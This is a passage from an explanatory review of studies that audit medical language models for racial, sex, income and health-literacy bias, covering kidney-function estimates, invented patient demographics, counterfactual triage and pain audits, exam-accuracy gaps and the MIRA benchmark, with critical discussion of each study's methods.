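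*A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* reports that Google researchers later asked two of the company's medical models the same nine questions. The newer model, Med-PaLM 2, answered appropriately on lung capacity, brain size and the genetic basis of race, but some of the problems that Omiye and colleagues described remained.

A model can also use a racial adjustment without mentioning it. To look for this, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, invented 20,000 patients with random ages, creatinine levels, sexes and races (Black or White). They asked each model for only the eGFR, then fitted an equation of the same form as the 2009 one to its answers. The fitted equation gave the multiplier for Black patients that best described that model's estimates.

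| Source of the estimate | Multiplier for Black patients |
|---|---|
| 2009 equation | 1.159 |
| 2021 equation | none |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 |

GPT-4 almost exactly reproduced the abandoned race adjustment, Claude applied a larger one than the original, and Gemini made almost no adjustment. GPT-4 and Claude also overestimated kidney function in general. GPT-4's average estimate was 111.7, compared with 92.7 from the 2021 equation for the same patients.

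GPT-4 estimated lung capacity to be 0.013 litres lower for Black men than for White men and 0.162 litres lower for Black women than for White women. These differences are far smaller than the 10–15% reduction it had described in one of its answers to Omiye and colleagues. A model's description of an adjustment is therefore a poor guide to how much it adjusts.

Although Han and colleagues published in 2026, they tested models from 2023 and 2024. It is unclear whether current models still use the old equations, because researchers have mostly tested newer models on other things. Gemini's result at least shows that a model of that generation could largely avoid the kidney error.

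### Which patients the models invent

A more common test asks a model to invent patients with a given disease and tallies their demographics. Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) introduced this test in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, using 18 conditions. They wrote ten prompts, ran each 100 times per condition, and compared the race and sex of the invented patients with US figures.

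GPT-4 exaggerated real differences between groups. Sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, is more common in Black people and in women, but 97% of the sarcoidosis patients GPT-4 described were Black and 81% were Black women, according to a summary in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*. In the smaller set of cases in the team's preprint, *Coding Inequity* (2023), every patient with rheumatoid arthritis or multiple sclerosis was a woman. Most patients with conditions that affect the sexes about equally, such as colon cancer, were men.

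In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on OpenAI's o3-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Both models came out in early 2025. Each model was run 100 times on each of ten prompts for the same 18 conditions, which produced 36,000 cases in total. The prompts specified a US population.

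For each condition, the researchers subtracted each group's real share of US patients from its share of the invented patients. If 60% of invented HIV patients were Black and the real figure was 40%, the misrepresentation would be +20 percentage points. The table gives the median across the 18 conditions, with the range in brackets.

| Group | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +44 (−12 to +75) | +31 (−21 to +81) |
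| Asian | −4.6 (−37 to 0) | −4.4 (−35 to +47) |
| Hispanic | −14 (−27 to +0.7) | −8.8 (−26 to +53) |
| White | −8.2 (−56 to +33) | −21 (−63 to +41) |
| Female | −27 (−47 to +31) | −23 (−47 to +33) |

DeepSeek-R1 was off by more than 20 points for at least one racial group in 16 of the 18 conditions, and o3-mini in 14. GPT-4 had been off by that much in 12, and had overrepresented Black patients by a median of 15 points. For sex, o3-mini was off by more than 20 points in 10 conditions and the other two models in 12 each.

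So the reasoning models were no better than GPT-4 and possibly worse. The comparison is less certain because Docking and colleagues took the GPT-4 figures from the earlier paper instead of running GPT-4 again. But they named the United States in their own prompts, which should have brought the reasoning models closer to US figures.

### From invented patients to real ones

These figures describe the patients the model depicts when given a disease. A real patient arrives with symptoms and needs to know which disease is likely, so the figures don't mean that a Black patient who asks o3-mini for advice will get a wrong answer 44% of the time.

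Docking and colleagues themselves note that part of the excess may come from the task. If 60% of patients with a disease are women and a model always describes the most typical patient, all the patients it describes will be women. This is an error of 40 percentage points, even if the model would have given the correct percentage when asked.

It can't explain everything, though, because both models also over-represented Black patients among people with high blood pressure, most of whom in the United States are not Black. Suppose a group makes up 13% of the population and has twice the disease rate of everyone else. Its share of patients is (0.13 × 2) ÷ (0.13 × 2 + 0.87), or 23%, so most patients are still from outside the group. Going from "more common in Black people" to "the patient is Black" confuses a higher rate with a majority. In a sample of 20 DeepSeek-R1 cases, the written reasoning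 did contain phrases such as "more prevalent in", with no figures.

If a model carried such a distortion into diagnosis, the under-represented patients could suffer most. In an invented example, 5% of people with a certain cough have disease X. Group G makes up 40% of those who have it and 20% of those who don't. By Bayes' rule, the odds of disease for a member of G are:

(0.05 ÷ 0.95) × (0.40 ÷ 0.20) = 0.105, a probability of 9.5%

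For everyone else, the odds are (0.05 ÷ 0.95) × (0.60 ÷ 0.80), which gives a probability of 3.8%. If G's share of patients is raised by 44 points to 84%, as in the o3-mini median, the estimate for members of G rises to 18%, which might lead to unnecessary tests. For everyone else it falls to 1%, and the correct diagnosis could drop off the list.

Zack and colleagues also tested whether models do this. They gave GPT-4 a set of 19 teaching cases in which race and sex should not affect the list of likely diagnoses, and varied the patient's race and sex. In their preprint, they report that these changes had a significant effect on the rank of the correct diagnosis in 37% of the cases. In one case, a sexually active teenager had a sore throat caused by mononucleosis. GPT-4 ranked mononucleosis first for every White patient, but for only 84% of Black men and 64% of Hispanic and Asian men. It ranked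 gonorrhoea first for the rest of these men.

GPT-4's answers also differed by the patient's sex. When the patient was short of breath because of a blood clot in the lung, GPT-4 ranked panic or anxiety higher as a possible diagnosis for women than for men, although the clot still came first on average. In another case, it rated a heart stress test as highly important for 70.5% of men and 57.5% of women. Across the 19 cases, it recommended advanced imaging for 34% of Black patients and 43% of White patients. However, no group did worse in every case.

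Other tests of diagnosis found less evidence of racial differences. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, cites a study by Ito and colleagues in which GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly by race. In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, GPT-5 showed no significant racial differences on text-only cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a few small ones. So the patients a model invents are a reason to test its advice but can't replace that test. They matter more directly when teachers use them to train students, or developers use them to train other models.

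### How the associations get in

If a model's training text often mentions a disease together with a group of people, the model learns to associate the two, whether the reason is biology, research interest, news coverage or prejudice. Models can pick up outdated medicine the same way. The 2009 kidney equation had twelve years to spread through textbooks, articles and websites before its replacement appeared, and even articles criticising its race multiplier repeat it.

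Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Care*, tested how closely models' associations between diseases and demographic groups match those in their training text. They used the Pile, a public collection of 825 gigabytes of English text, and two families of models trained only on it. For 89 diseases, they counted how often the disease's name appeared near words for each racial group and sex. Then they measured the probability each model assigned to sentences such as "[disease] patients are usually [group] in America", and ranked the groups by that probability.

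For 15 of the diseases, they also had US government figures on who has each disease. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, near 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Tau between the models' rankings and real prevalence was near zero. The models' rankings usually agreed better with the word counts, especially for sex.

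The models' rankings by race still matched their training text only weakly. White people were mentioned most often with 87 of the 89 diseases, but the models often ranked Black people first. For sex, the larger models followed the word counts less closely than the smaller ones. The counts were also crude, because "white blood cells" counted as a mention of White people. *Cross-Care* supports the idea that models reflect their training text more than reality, but word frequency explains only part of what they learn.

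Further training on human feedback or additional medical text did not fix the mismatch. None of the widely used open models that Chen and colleagues tested, including versions with this training, had a tau above 0.35 with real prevalence. Llama 2 models tended to favour Black people as the typical patients when prompted in English and Spanish, but White people when prompted in Chinese and French.

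Stronger evidence would come from changing the training text and seeing whether the model changes. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) comes closer to this by comparing models trained on a collection of health texts with models trained on general web text. The models differed in how likely they were to prescribe opioids to different groups of patients. The health-trained models over-prescribed to American Indian and Middle Eastern patients and under-prescribed to older people, so restricting the training text to medicine did not remove bias.

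*How does my language model understand clinical text?* (Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, 2025) found that models handle clinical terms better when the terms appear more often in training text. It also found that a noticeable share of documents supports disputed medical claims, which models can repeat. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) points out that developers rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders cannot run such checks on most commercial models.

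### When a group's rate becomes a child's risk

An association that holds across a population can mislead when a model applies it to one person. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same child, different risk* by asking seven chatbots, including GPT-5.3 Instant, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3, about childhood obesity. They described two ten-year-olds who differed in one trait, stated that all other conditions were equal, and asked which child had the higher risk. The questions covered six topics, such as diet, sleep and family history, and the researchers took the majority answer from three runs.

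The table shows the number of topics, out of six, in which each chatbot chose the Black, Hispanic or low-income child when both children had the same risk factor, such as short sleep.

| Chatbot | Black rather than White | Hispanic rather than White | Low-income rather than high-income |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Claude | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| DeepSeek | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini | 6 | 6 | 6 |
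| GLM | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Grok | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Qwen | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Black and Hispanic children in the United States have higher obesity rates than White children, and poverty is among the best-established risk factors. But much of the racial difference comes from things such as food, income and neighbourhood, which the question had made equal. Choosing the Black child anyway treats race itself as the cause. This is clearest in the topic of family history, where both children had two obese parents. Every chatbot except ChatGPT still chose the minority child over the White child in all three racial comparisons, which included Asian children.

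The wording may have encouraged this. "Which child" invites a choice, and a chatbot could reasonably take "all other conditions are equal" to cover only the facts in the prompt. The White child also came first in the template, which could have had some effect, but order can't be the whole explanation, because the low-income child also came first and the chatbots nearly always chose that child.

ChatGPT answered that the risk was equal in all six Black–White comparisons. That is the most defensible answer given the wording, but Wang and colleagues caution that it may reflect a learned tendency to avoid race. A chatbot with that tendency could leave out real differences in children's exposure to risk when answering a parent or a school.

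The team also asked each chatbot about a single child without mentioning race or income, and two physicians scored the 126 answers. None contained stigmatising language, so all seven chatbots would have passed a check for offensive wording.

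## Experiments that state the patient's race, sex or social position

The simplest counterfactual audits state the patient's race, sex, income or housing in the prompt. Two of the largest reported different results. In 2025, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York reported that nine models changed their recommendations with the patient's background. In November 2026, Young and Matthews reported almost no effect of race or sex on how 17 models assessed and treated pain. The largest effects in the Mount Sinai audit involved traits and decisions that the pain audit didn't test, which helps reconcile the results.

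### Nine models in the emergency department

Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which researchers gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 versions of the patient's background, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients and no further testing more often for low-income patients. Some models also escalated care because of the patient's background, especially by recommending mental-health assessments.

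In *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024) report the sizes of these effects in an earlier, smaller version of the experiment. They used 500 cases written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two physicians reviewed 200 of them, and fewer than 5% needed changes. Each case had one version with no identity label and 23 that named a trait, such as being Black, homeless or high-income. GPT-4o and eight open models answered four multiple-choice questions about every version, for a total of 432,000 answers.

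| Question | Models with significant differences (of nine) | Examples, compared with the unlabelled patient |
|---|---|---|
| Does the patient need a mental-health assessment? | 9 | +73.3% for homeless patients and +40.6% for transgender men (GPT-4o); +36.4% for bisexual patients (Qwen-2-72B) |
| Where should treatment happen, from outpatient care to intensive care? | 7 | +13.6% for homeless patients (Phi-3.5-mini) |
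| Which further tests, from none to advanced imaging? | 4 | +7.4% for high-income patients (Qwen-2-72B) |
| Is the case urgent? | 2 | +3.0% for homeless patients (Gemma-2-9B); +2.7% for Black and Native American patients (Llama-3.1-70B) |

The preprint's methods section doesn't define these percentages clearly. For homeless patients and GPT-4o, the preprint also gives a score difference of 0.84, which on a yes/no question would mean 84 more recommendations per 100 patients. The effect is very large on either reading of the percentages.

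Race had much less influence on urgency. With all nine models combined, Black, Native American, homeless and transgender patients scored 0.015 to 0.018 higher for urgency on a scale from 0 to 1, which is fewer than two extra "urgent" decisions per 100 patients.

Omar and colleagues asked each version of a question only once, so they could not measure how much the answers vary when the same version is repeated. This matters less because they compared average scores instead of counting changed answers.

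Multiple testing is a bigger worry. Comparing 23 groups with the control on four questions in nine models makes 828 tests, of which about 41 could come out significant by chance. The preprint's methods section contains no mention of a correction for this. Some of the small effects on urgency, such as the Llama result (p = 0.035), could therefore be due to chance. The mental-health effects are too large to be explained that way, and they appeared in all nine models.

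A newer model did no better. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases with 32 labels. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended mental-health screening in 100% of cases, whatever the reason for the visit, compared with 41–73% for similar groups with GPT-4o. GPT-5 also rated several marginalised groups as more urgent while recommending less advanced testing for them, which is hard to explain as general caution.

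The mental-health effect also appeared outside the emergency department. Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, tested ten models on 100 invented bowel and stomach cases. They used 33 identity labels and an unlabelled control, and asked four questions about each version, for 136,000 responses in total. The clearest differences again concerned referral to mental-health care:

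| Patient, compared with no label | Odds ratio for mental-health referral | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Black and homeless | 1.63 | 1.33–1.99 |
| Black transgender woman | 1.50 | 1.23–1.84 |
| Low-income | 1.49 | 1.21–1.82 |
| Unemployed | 1.48 | 1.21–1.81 |
| Black transgender man | 1.44 | 1.18–1.77 |

If the models referred 30% of unlabelled patients, an odds ratio of 1.63 would mean they referred about 41% of Black homeless patients, which is less than a 63% increase. Homeless patients of every race had higher odds of referral, so housing seems to matter more here than race. All five results remained statistically significant after Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple testing.

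These effects are smaller than GPT-5's 100%. Referral may also be more reasonable here, because psychological therapy is an established treatment for irritable bowel syndrome, but that would be a reason to offer it to any patient with the condition, whatever their income.

### A pain audit with almost no effect of race or sex

Young and Matthews asked models to rate a patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decide whether to give an opioid. They compared the answers for a White man with those for seven other patients with the same case (a White woman, and Black, Hispanic and Asian men and women). The prompt either stated the patient's race and sex or suggested them with a name. Study 1 tested four small open models on six cases. Study 2 tested 17 models in 24 configurations (each is one model at one setting, such as with step-by-step reasoning switched on) and added 50 cases from Q-Pain, a public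 set written by a clinical expert.

When the pilot cases included the patient's own pain score, the models copied that number in 61% to 100% of answers, depending on the model. An audit using those cases would have found no bias because the models weren't assessing the pain. Young and Matthews therefore replaced the score with a description of behaviour, such as pacing the room and grimacing.

None of the differences in Study 1 and none of the 1,386 comparisons in Study 2 were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. For pain ratings, the results are evidence of similar treatment, because every difference was equivalent to zero within one point, and 237 of the 238 differences on the Q-Pain cases were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point.

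A gap is harder to rule out in the opioid decisions. Study 1 couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. On Q-Pain, equivalence tests put 229 of 238 differences in how often models offered an opioid within ten points, but only 170 within five. For high doses, the numbers were 222 and 118. Ten points is a wide margin, since the gap between men and women was 11 points in the emergency-department cohort that Young and Matthews cite. A difference that passes the ten-point test is smaller than that human gap, but could still be half its size.

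Q-Pain could also miss some kinds of bias. In nine of the 17 configurations tested, the model offered the White man an opioid at least 95% of the time, so it could hardly offer one to other patients more often. The expert's reference answer for all 50 cases was to offer a low dose, so researchers can't use the set to test whether models wrongly give opioids to some groups.

When Young and Matthews corrected for multiple comparisons within each configuration instead of across the whole study, six differences remained statistically significant. In all six, a Black patient got a higher pain rating or more opioids than the White man. For example, with reasoning on, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered Black men an opioid ten percentage points more often than White men. The differences in pain ratings were at most 0.17 points, too small to matter clinically.

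The choice of model mattered far more. For the same White man, one small model recommended the high dose in 6% of answers and another in 93%. Gemma 3 recommended it about 25 percentage points more often when a commercial provider ran it than when a compressed copy ran on the researchers' own computer. The two copies also differed in software and prompt format, so compression may not be the cause. If hospitals with poorer patients tend to buy different systems, those patients could get different care even if every system passes an audit for racial bias.

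### Why the findings differ

The two teams mostly tested different traits. Young and Matthews varied only race and sex, while the largest effects in the Mount Sinai work involved homelessness, sexual orientation and gender identity. Their results on race, which both tested, are fairly similar. The Mount Sinai preprint found slightly more urgent care for Black patients, and Young and Matthews's pain audit found slightly higher pain ratings for them.

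An emergency-triage audit by Jarrett and colleagues (2026), described by Young and Matthews, found the same split within a single experiment. Homelessness, psychiatric history, substance use, age and frequent visits led to harmful changes in who should be seen first, judged against patients' outcomes, but race, language and insurance did not. This is good evidence that the effect depends on the trait, because the task was the same throughout.

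The influence of a patient's identity also depends on the type of decision. In the pain audit, the medical case explained 79% to 99% of the variation in Q-Pain severity ratings, leaving little for identity to influence. A case about abdominal pain gives almost no information about whether the patient needs a mental-health assessment, so a label such as "transgender" may be the only apparent clue. This would explain why the Mount Sinai effects were largest for mental health and smallest for urgency.

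Newer models seem to show less racial bias in pain care. Q-Pain found significant differences by race and gender in GPT-2 and GPT-3, but Cameron Young and colleagues later found none in GPT-4 and Gemini on 40 real cases. A test of the released product ChatGPT Health also found no significant effect of race. Young and Matthews suggest that developers' later training may have taught models to handle explicit racial labels carefully, though they didn't test this. If so, the training hasn't generalised well, since GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o on LGBTQIA+ labels.

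Some of the disagreement is statistical. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an earlier audit by Young and Matthews, swapped the patient's gender and first name in emergency cases. Five commercial models changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of their triage answers. Such flip rates can be high even when neither sex does worse on average, so they aren't necessarily worse than the pain results. Stricter statistics can't eliminate the mental-health findings, however, because the gastroenterology results remained significant after correction.

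### When a social label is clinical information

Someone who sleeps outdoors may be unable to keep a wound clean, refrigerate insulin or answer a call about a test result, so a doctor might sensibly keep that person in hospital. Homeless people also have higher rates of serious mental illness. Some of the extra admissions the models recommended could therefore be appropriate.

A large gap in advice does not prove bias. Suppose a mental-health assessment is worthwhile if the patient has at least a 20% chance of a treatable problem, and that chance is 10% for a typical emergency patient and 30% for a homeless one. A model that follows this rule will recommend an assessment for every homeless patient and nobody else, so a 20-percentage-point difference in risk produces a 100-point difference in how often it recommends one.

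This defence fails for income. Poorer people are in worse health on average, so if income is relevant to who needs a scan, it should generally lead to more scans for them, yet the models recommended fewer. Cost is the obvious alternative explanation, but a model can mention cost and still recommend the test, as with the colonoscopy example in the first section.

The medical case for different answers is also weak for sexual orientation. Gay and bisexual people have higher average rates of depression, which might justify asking about mood more readily. But the US Preventive Services Task Force recommends depression screening for all adults, so a model applying that advice would recommend screening whether or not the prompt mentioned orientation.

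Whether a patient's homelessness should change a model's advice depends on the decision. It is easy to justify a longer stay or a call to a social worker, but hard to justify changing how quickly someone with chest pain is seen. Jarrett and colleagues found that homelessness changed triage priority in harmful ways, so although it may be relevant to care, the models seem to have used it badly.

The way these prompts introduce the label may exaggerate the effect. Doctors seldom mention sexual orientation in a note about abdominal pain unless they think it matters, so a model may have learned to treat any mention of it as a sign that it does. Comparing a labelled patient with an unlabelled one can't separate this from a reaction to the group. Comparing a bisexual patient with a heterosexual one would be better, because both have a label. The income result is stronger because high-income and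 low-income patients both had labels, and their test recommendations moved in opposite directions.

Unneeded mental-health referrals can be harmful, even though they look like extra care, because they take time and can encourage a doctor to put physical symptoms down to distress. An audit should therefore record whether each change leads to too much care or too little. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), which covers children's emergency cases, counts over-triage and under-triage separately.

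### Whether the answer is correct

The results so far all show shifts in recommendations. The models picked from short lists or gave a number, so these audits provide little evidence about whether an explanation was false or left something out. Researchers can test accuracy with exam questions, which have known correct answers.

Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2025) report the largest accuracy gaps, in *AMQA*, a dataset they later renamed FairMedQA. They took 801 questions from the US medical licensing exam and removed the patient's identity. A language model wrote contrasting backgrounds for Black and White, female and male, and low-income and high-income patients. If a background did not change the answer of a test model, GPT-4o-mini, the system could rewrite it up to twice.

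GPT-4.1, the least affected of five models, was right 14.9 percentage points more often for White patients than for Black patients. The gap was 10.9 points between men and women, and 13.2 between high-income and low-income patients. Qwen-Max had gaps of 25 to 29 points. When GPT-4.1 answered a question correctly for only one of the Black and White patients, it was almost always the White patient. This happened on 16.2% of the questions, so the 14.9-point gap implies that the reverse happened on about 1.3%.

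But an older test, which changed only the label, found much smaller gaps in the same models. The table gives the differences in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | Men and women, label only | Men and women, with background | White and Black, label only | White and Black, with background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.5 | 16.9 | 1.1 | 20.1 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 14.1 | 4.2 | 18.7 |

One of Xiao and colleagues' examples suggests that the larger gaps, which they present as a sign that their test is better at exposing bias, could arise because the patient descriptions change the evidence for the correct answer. In the example, a man has lost some hearing after chemotherapy for bladder cancer, and the question is how the drug works. In one version he is White, heterosexual and affluent, and is treated at a nationally recognised cancer centre. In the other he is Black, bisexual and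 poor, and his insurance made him ineligible for certain standard treatments. The correct answer depends on recognising the drug as cisplatin, a standard treatment. The insurance detail is a reason to doubt that answer, whatever his race.

Two physicians' worth of review wouldn't fix this, because the example also changes sexual orientation and income along with race.

Four reviewers, two of them with medical training, checked all 4,806 versions and edited fewer than 100. The dataset shows that a plausible social background can lead a model to a wrong answer on a question it would otherwise get right, but it doesn't measure the effect of race alone. A later version with twelve models found gaps of 3 to 19 points, according to Young and Matthews.

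Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) also used exam questions in *Beyond Accuracy*, but counted changed answers rather than wrong ones. They added six race-and-sex descriptions, one at a time, to each of 150 questions and compared six models' answers with their answers to the original questions. The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons, or 20.3%. Some of the changes may have been from wrong to right.

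It is hard to conclude much from this figure. The models ran at a setting that makes answers vary, and the paper doesn't report how often answers changed when the same prompt was repeated. The added text also contradicted some cases. One prompt began with a 45-year-old White male and then described a 25-year-old woman with double vision. The overall rate also doesn't match the paper's own results. Each of the six models contributed the same number of comparisons, so the overall rate should equal the average of their individual rates, which is 36%.

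*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tested models' accuracy on 286 published diagnostic puzzles, changing only the patient's race and sex. Three radiologists judged whether each diagnosis was correct. Given written descriptions of the scans, GPT-5 was right 80.5% to 82.3% of the time across all groups and prompts. Under the basic prompt, the results were compatible with its accuracy being anywhere from about one percentage point lower for Black men than for White men to about three points higher.

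Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy differed by around two percentage points between a few groups. Under one of three prompts, it was right for 53.4% of Black men and 55.5% of White men. That difference was not significant, but Hispanic men differed significantly from White men, and Asian men from both Black and Hispanic men. When GPT-5 had to read the images itself, it was right for 48.4% of Black women and 51.0% of White and Hispanic women.

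Chance could explain the pattern that led the radiology team to conclude that the models were biased. Ten of 216 race comparisons were significant without correction for multiple comparisons, and about eleven would be if race had no effect. Black patients were the worse-off group in four of the ten. If each of the four racial groups were equally likely to be the worse-off group in each comparison, there would be more than a one in five chance of Black patients being worse off in at least four.

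When only the label describing the patient changes, the accuracy gaps are mostly small or uncertain. The big gaps appear when the prompt adds a whole social background. Those results are harder to interpret, but the prompts are closer to what a real patient might type.

### The text that patients read

Very few of these experiments examine the explanation a patient would receive. In *Dr. Bias*, Kondrup and Imouza (2025) used Llama-3-8B, a small open model, to generate 42,000 advice messages for 84 combinations of age, sex and ethnicity. The advice for intersex patients was longer and harder to read than the advice for men and women. Advice for Native American and Pacific Islander patients was also harder to read than advice for White and Asian patients.

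These differences are in readability. Kondrup and Imouza didn't score accuracy or completeness, and a longer answer may contain more useful information. The text was also very hard to read for every group, with an average school grade level of 22.5 for men and 24.6 for intersex patients. The grades may be this high partly because readability formulas can count a bulleted list as one very long sentence. Each profile also had its own 500 questions, so the study didn't compare answers to identical questions.

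Kondrup and Imouza found that models gave Black patients longer and more complex advice, but a study by Amin and colleagues (2024), cited in the radiology paper, found that models simplified radiology reports to a lower reading level for Black patients. Neither result shows which patients were better informed.

A small diabetes study comes closest to measuring completeness. In *Chatbots and Diabetes*, Wu, Tewari and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots what a 52-year-old with uncontrolled diabetes should do after recently becoming unable to read small print. They asked once as a man and once as a woman, then checked each answer for ten keywords based on eye-care guidelines.

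| Chatbot | Keywords for the woman | Keywords for the man |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT o1 | 7 | 6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 | 8 |

DeepSeek's answers to the man and the woman both mentioned an eye exam, but only the man's advised seeing an eye doctor and conveyed urgency. This difference affects actionability as well as completeness, because the symptom suggests swelling at the centre of the retina, which can threaten sight. The woman's answer also left out kidneys and feet, though only hers mentioned diabetes education.

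Wu and colleagues used one question and described no repeat runs, so the gap could easily be random. ChatGPT and Claude each covered one more keyword for the woman, so the difference did not go in the same direction for every chatbot. The researchers also asked GPT-4.5 to rate the answers for gender bias, with higher scores meaning less bias. It gave DeepSeek 9.5 out of 10 and gave ChatGPT the lowest score because of a difference in tone.

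## Experiments that vary education and health literacy

People rarely mention their race when they ask a chatbot about a vaccine, but their wording suggests how much medicine they know. In May 2026, Xu and colleagues released the MIRA benchmark to test whether that wording changes how much information people get. MIRA varies the wording of the question without describing the person asking. It scores whole explanations, whereas most of the audits in the previous section recorded the model's choice from a short list.

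### Sixty questions in 72 versions each

Medically trained collaborators wrote 60 questions on low-risk topics such as HPV vaccination, osteoporosis and hives, leaving out self-harm, psychosis and emergencies. The team then prepared each question in eight styles, which varied the language (English or Chinese), the phrasing (formal or colloquial) and whether the wording suggested high or low health literacy, meaning how well someone understands health information. For example, a high-literacy version asks about age restrictions for "the 9-valent HPV vaccine", while a low-literacy version asks what ages can get "the 9-type HPV shot".

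Each style came in three formats (a bare question, a polite opening or a sentence of background) and three framings. One framing cited a medical authority, one was neutral, and one acknowledged that the model is not a doctor. The total was 60 × 8 × 3 × 3 = 4,320 prompts.

GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and Llama 3.3 70B answered every prompt at temperature zero. A smaller OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, scored the 21,600 answers from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The main score measures information loss, which Xu and colleagues call "underinformative simplification". Plain wording alone does not worsen the score. An answer scores 2 if it keeps the core information but softens one or two details. It scores 3 if vague phrases replace a threshold, timeline, mechanism, warning or next step, so that the reader can't judge the situation alone.

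Completeness and actionability each have a separate score on the same scale. Advice that says only "see a doctor" scores 4 or 5 for actionability, while advice to seek care if symptoms last more than 48 hours or a fever passes 38.5°C scores 1.

The table shows how each change to the prompt affected the scores. Positive numbers mean worse answers.

| Change to the prompt | Information loss | Completeness | Actionability |
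|---|---|---|---|
| Low instead of high health literacy | +0.117 | +0.099 | +0.078 |
| Colloquial instead of formal | −0.003 | −0.015 | −0.039 |
| Chinese instead of English | −0.145 | −0.154 | −0.113 |
| Cites a medical authority | +0.044 | +0.044 | +0.015 |
| Says the model is not a doctor | +0.035 | +0.016 | +0.039 |

Low-literacy wording made answers worse on all three measures. Colloquial phrasing alone made almost no difference to information loss, so the models were probably reacting to vocabulary more than to a chatty tone. They almost never refused or padded their answers with disclaimers, and the 230 answers that annotators checked contained no factual errors. (A sample of 230 without errors is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.3%.)

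### How large the gap is

A gap of 0.117 would result if about 12 in every 100 answers got one point worse and the rest stayed the same. All five models showed a gap, ranging from 0.090 for Qwen to 0.158 for GPT-5.4.

Xu and colleagues also counted pairs of answers in which the low-literacy version was clearly worse, which they define as a difference of at least two points. This happened in 13% to 18% of pairs, depending on the model. However, their averages fit a one-point threshold better. If 17.5% of GPT-5.4's answers had dropped by at least two points, its average gap would have been at least 0.35 unless many other answers had improved.

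The choice of model seems to matter much more than literacy, mostly because of Llama, the oldest of the five models. Average information loss ranged from 2.16 for DeepSeek to 2.95 for Llama, a spread nearly seven times the literacy gap. Without Llama, the range is 2.16 to 2.32, and the literacy gap is about 70% of that spread. On these averages, someone who asks DeepSeek a low-literacy question gets about as much information as someone who asks GPT-5.4 a high-literacy one.

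Four of the models gave more informative answers to Chinese prompts than to English ones, with differences ranging from 0.11 points for Claude to 0.34 for GPT-5.4. Llama's Chinese answers scored 0.15 points lower than its English ones. The literacy gap was almost the same in both languages, so the effects of language and literacy add together. The language result depends on GPT-5.4-mini applying the scale equally strictly to Chinese and English text, which is difficult for any scorer.

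### Whether both versions ask for the same thing

A technical question may call for a more detailed answer. A question about a vaccine's "mechanism of immune protection" might need a paragraph on antibodies, while a question about how a shot helps protect the body could be answered in one sentence. MIRA marks both answers against the same checklist, so part of the gap could come from differences between the questions.

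Some of the low-literacy versions also omit information needed to answer the question. The high-literacy question about anxiety names the GAD-7, a standard seven-item questionnaire. The colloquial low-literacy version in English mentions only a 7-question checklist about worry, and the Chinese one doesn't give the number of questions. A model that can't identify the questionnaire can't explain how to score it. Real patients forget names too, so they would still get worse answers. But the chatbot would be failing to work out what they mean, and telling it to include more detail wouldn't fix that.

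The drop in actionability is harder to explain this way, because the sample technical questions don't ask for next steps any more than the plain ones do. The drop could still be a side effect of length, if technical questions get longer answers that cover more of everything, including next steps.

Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, compared technical and plain questions while keeping the evidence fixed. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries of clinical trials and asked whether a treatment worked. Two answers to the same technical question agreed on the direction of the evidence 76.1% of the time. For plain questions the figure was 75.5%, so plain wording did not make the models' conclusions noticeably less stable. (The noise is striking in itself, since about a quarter of repeated questions led to a different conclusion.)

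This result is only partly reassuring. Yun and colleagues compared answers within each style, which doesn't show that a plain question and its technical version lead to the same conclusion. They also didn't measure completeness. Their rewording shows how hard it is to keep the meaning the same. In one pair, "adjuvant radiotherapy and/or chemotherapy" for uterine carcinosarcoma became "treatment after surgery" for womb cancer, a much broader question. The trial summaries probably helped the models recover the narrower meaning, and a chatbot without them would have to guess.

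A simple extension of MIRA could distinguish between the explanations. Both versions of the question could end with the same request for the age limits, mechanism, warnings and next steps. Any remaining gap could not then come from differences in the request.

### Whether a model can score a gap this small

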